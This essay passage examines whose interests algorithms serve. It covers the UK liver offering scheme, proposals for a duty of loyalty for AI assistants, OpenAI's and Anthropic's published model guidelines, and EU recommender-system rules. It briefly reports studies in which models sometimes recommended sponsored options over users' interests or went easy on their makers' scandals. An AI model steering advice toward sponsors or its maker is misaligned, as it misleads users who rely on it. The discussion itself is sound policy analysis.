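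NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) records that the new estimates came into use in October 2022, almost three years after the decision to set up the group. In May 2023, the model for patients without cancer stopped taking into account whether they were in hospital. In April 2025, the patient organisations were still asking whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

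Some patients now bypass the score. NHS Blood and Transplant reserves about 10% of the livers that reach this stage for patients with conditions that the usual measures of liver disease capture poorly, and ranks them by waiting time. It has also given priority to people whose chronic liver disease suddenly becomes acute. King's College Hospital reports that 42 of 52 such patients received a transplant in a pilot, and that 77% were alive a year later. The ten who did not receive one all died within 13 days, though they may have been sicker to begin with.

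### What openness achieved

At first, the scheme did well by its own measures. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, with no drop in survival after transplant. The later record is less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since it began, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%.

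Because the aims and the list of factors were public, outsiders could model the scores, find the difference between age groups and argue about whether it was justified. An older patient who would die within months and a younger one who would lose decades both have a serious claim, and publishing the formula does not settle which is stronger. The patient organisations still said that the weight of each factor was unclear and asked for independent review of the calculation.

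An official review of the scheme followed. Its draft recommendations were to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, add an appeals process, and offer a tool for calculating scores, according to PSC Support's *NLOS* response of September 2025. PSC Support, which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (a bile duct disease often diagnosed in younger adults), was deeply concerned that changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

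In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-authored the Edinburgh modelling study, so a critic of the algorithm is now helping to replace it.

The scheme also divides responsibility, which answers part of Thoma's worry. NHS Blood and Transplant is responsible for the ranking, and its policy makes the recipient's surgeon responsible for accepting or declining a particular liver, so neither has to defend the other's choice. The surgeon can decide purely in the patient's interest. Hospitals themselves choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which accounted for about a quarter of transplants under the scheme. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its patients because doctors can make up for a low score. Such discretion helps patients whom the formula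 serves badly, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

### A duty of loyalty to the user

A surgeon can act for one patient because someone else is responsible for the whole list of patients, but a chatbot company has no such division of labour. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* proposes that the company should owe loyalty to the user and that conversational agents should be treated as fiduciaries, the legal term for people such as doctors, lawyers and investment advisers who must act in the interests of those who depend on them. The duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the agents, which answers the objection that a tool cannot owe a duty to anyone.

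Earlier proposals for "information fiduciaries" mainly addressed companies' power over personal data. This one bases the duty on design, because an assistant that appears attentive and competent invites the kind of trust people place in an adviser. The argument fits chatbots well, but it might let a company escape the duty by making its assistant sound more mechanical, even if a sponsor still influenced the recommendations.

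The duty has three main parts:

- **Best interests.** The assistant must act in good faith for the user, though it may make honest mistakes. It could still give information about vaping or gambling, with a warning about the risks.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The provider must remove a conflict or disclose it, or the assistant must decline to answer. If payday lenders fund a platform, its assistant would have to say so when someone asks about small-business loans.
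- **Privacy.** The provider may not sell, share or use what the user reveals in ways that harm the user.

Disclosure is required whenever a reasonable person would think the assistant is compromised by its ownership, financial interests or political incentives. Disclosure is the least demanding way to deal with a conflict of interest and probably the least effective, since "Sponsored" labels did little to change which books people chose. A patient who learns of a surgeon's financial interest can ask another surgeon, but a chatbot's disclosure is much less useful if the user cannot tell which part of the answer to discount.

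A narrow duty of loyalty forbids the provider from benefiting itself at the user's expense without consent, while a broad one requires it to do what is best for the user. An assistant that hides a $300 flight to earn commission on a $600 one breaches both. A provider that sacrifices one user's interests for other users may breach only the broad duty. Google's detours mainly benefited other drivers, so they might satisfy the narrow duty but would breach the broad one unless the driver agreed. The same applies to giving someone an untested option so that later users can learn from it.

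### Loyalty to people with opposed interests

The obvious objection to the broad duty is that it could harm third parties. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* would let an assistant refuse illegal or highly unethical requests, and suggests considering whether the harm falls on the user or on others. This covers the worst cases but gives little guidance on ordinary, legal harms to other people. For example, a loyal assistant might send a driver past a school to save a minute, or help a landlord find the highest rent increase the law allows.

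Human professions tolerate much of this because the other side can have an adviser too. But giving everyone a loyal adviser can leave them all worse off. In the bypass network, every driver's average journey is longer when each app is loyal to its own user than when drivers take turns on the slower road. Thoma cites a similar argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that owners of self-driving cars would each pick a selfish setting, even though they would all prefer everyone to pick an altruistic one. A loyal adviser could recommend joining an arrangement such as taking turns, but could not impose it without the client's agreement.

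A provider with a billion users will also regularly advise both sides of a dispute. A lawyer would normally have to turn one of them away. Suppose a seller tells an assistant that she would accept $7,000 for her car, and the buyer tells the same assistant that he would pay $9,000. If the provider used the seller's conversation to advise the buyer, the buyer could offer $7,000 and keep the $2,000 difference. The privacy duty would protect the seller, but an aggregate objective that adds up dollars would not, because the price only moves money between users. If the provider keeps the conversations separate, the same model can advise both of them much as two lawyers from different firms would.

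Separate conversations do not resolve the conflict between users who are competing for one thing. If 200 people ask the same assistant to improve their applications for one job, it can help each of them loyally, but 199 will still be disappointed. If an employer then uses the model to choose among them, the model cannot be loyal to every applicant in the broad sense.

Some fiduciaries serve people with opposed interests. A trustee may invest for one person who receives the income now and another who will inherit the capital later, and must treat them fairly without maximising the outcome for either. For a navigation app or a recommendation feed, this is probably a better model than the personal lawyer. But it means accepting an aggregate objective, with limits on how badly the system may treat anyone, and giving up the promise that the system works only for its user.

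### What OpenAI and Anthropic say their models serve

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and neither promises undivided loyalty to the user. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, within firm limits and subject to human oversight. Instructions are normally the best evidence of what people value.

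The phrase "human intent" does not specify whose intent counts when a business and its customer want different things. Earlier versions of the Model Spec generally gave instructions from developers, meaning the businesses that build on OpenAI's models, priority over those from users. The "No other objectives" commitment addresses OpenAI's own interest in revenue. Society's interests are covered mainly by the limits and the aim of minimising harm. When instructions don't cover a situation, the model has to judge what the person would want and how much harm to others is too much.

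Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should by default give the most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that deploy it, and then to users, though this order is not strict. A business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Whatever the business wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests. Claude should avoid harming Anthropic through its own conduct, but should not otherwise favour the company when giving advice.

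It can be hard to tell whether an operator is limiting Claude or using it against the user. A travel company may reasonably limit Claude to the flights it sells, but telling Claude not to mention a flight at half the price is much closer to using it against the traveller. The constitution leaves many such cases to Claude's judgement. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus, released shortly before the constitution, sometimes recommended the sponsored flight but almost never the payday loan.

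The constitution also applies an aggregate objective to individual answers. Because Claude usually cannot verify who is asking, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask "what response policy would be best overall". Suppose 1,000 people ask a question about dangerous chemicals, and the answer gives 999 of them 1 unit of benefit each but lets the other do 500 units of harm. The net benefit is 499 units, so Claude should answer. If the harm were 5,000 units, Claude should refuse, even though 999 honest people would go without an answer. This applies the designer's perspective, in Thoma's sense, to a conversation with one person. It also requires Claude to estimate both the harm and how many people would cause it.

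These documents describe the companies' aims, but the models' behaviour can differ. Finke and Casper found that models from both companies were somewhat lenient about their own makers' scandals. The documents are still useful to auditors, who can compare a model's behaviour with a stated aim instead of guessing the aim.

### What European law requires platforms to disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish these documents. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires some disclosure for recommender systems. Meßmer and Degeling explain that these include any automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or decide its order or prominence.

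Article 27 requires platforms, except small ones, to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them easily where the ranked content appears.

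Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, to give each of their recommender systems at least one option that does not use profiling. Profiling is automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. A feed that shows the newest posts first is one such option.

Neither article explicitly requires a company to disclose its objective. Meßmer and Degeling describe how Facebook once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Under Article 27, Facebook would have to name reactions if they were among its most significant criteria, and explain why they mattered. It could say that reactions show what people find interesting, which might be true but would not tell users whether the system was maximising their satisfaction, their time on the site or the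 company's revenue. The duty to give reasons comes closest to requiring companies to disclose their objective, and a strict regulator could demand a more specific explanation.

Regulators can learn more than users can. The Act lets them require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, and those platforms must pay for independent audits. Meßmer and Degeling warn that without clear standards, companies could use the audits to make their existing practices look legitimate.

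Enforcement has so far dealt more with users' options than with systems' objectives. In June 2025, the European Commission made commitments by the shopping site AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of its recommendations. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had been returning people who chose a feed without profiling to the profiled one when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to preserve their choice and make the option easier to find. That December, the Commission fined X €120 million over its verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not over how it ranks posts.

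In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its highly personalised recommendations and features such as endless scrolling. Unlike a rule about listing parameters, this preliminary finding challenges the effects of maximising engagement.

The option without profiling limits what a platform knows about the user, but the platform can keep the same objective. In the earlier example, the provider that maximised revenue served Y to both users even though it could tell them apart. User A could turn profiling off and still get the same useless output without knowing why.
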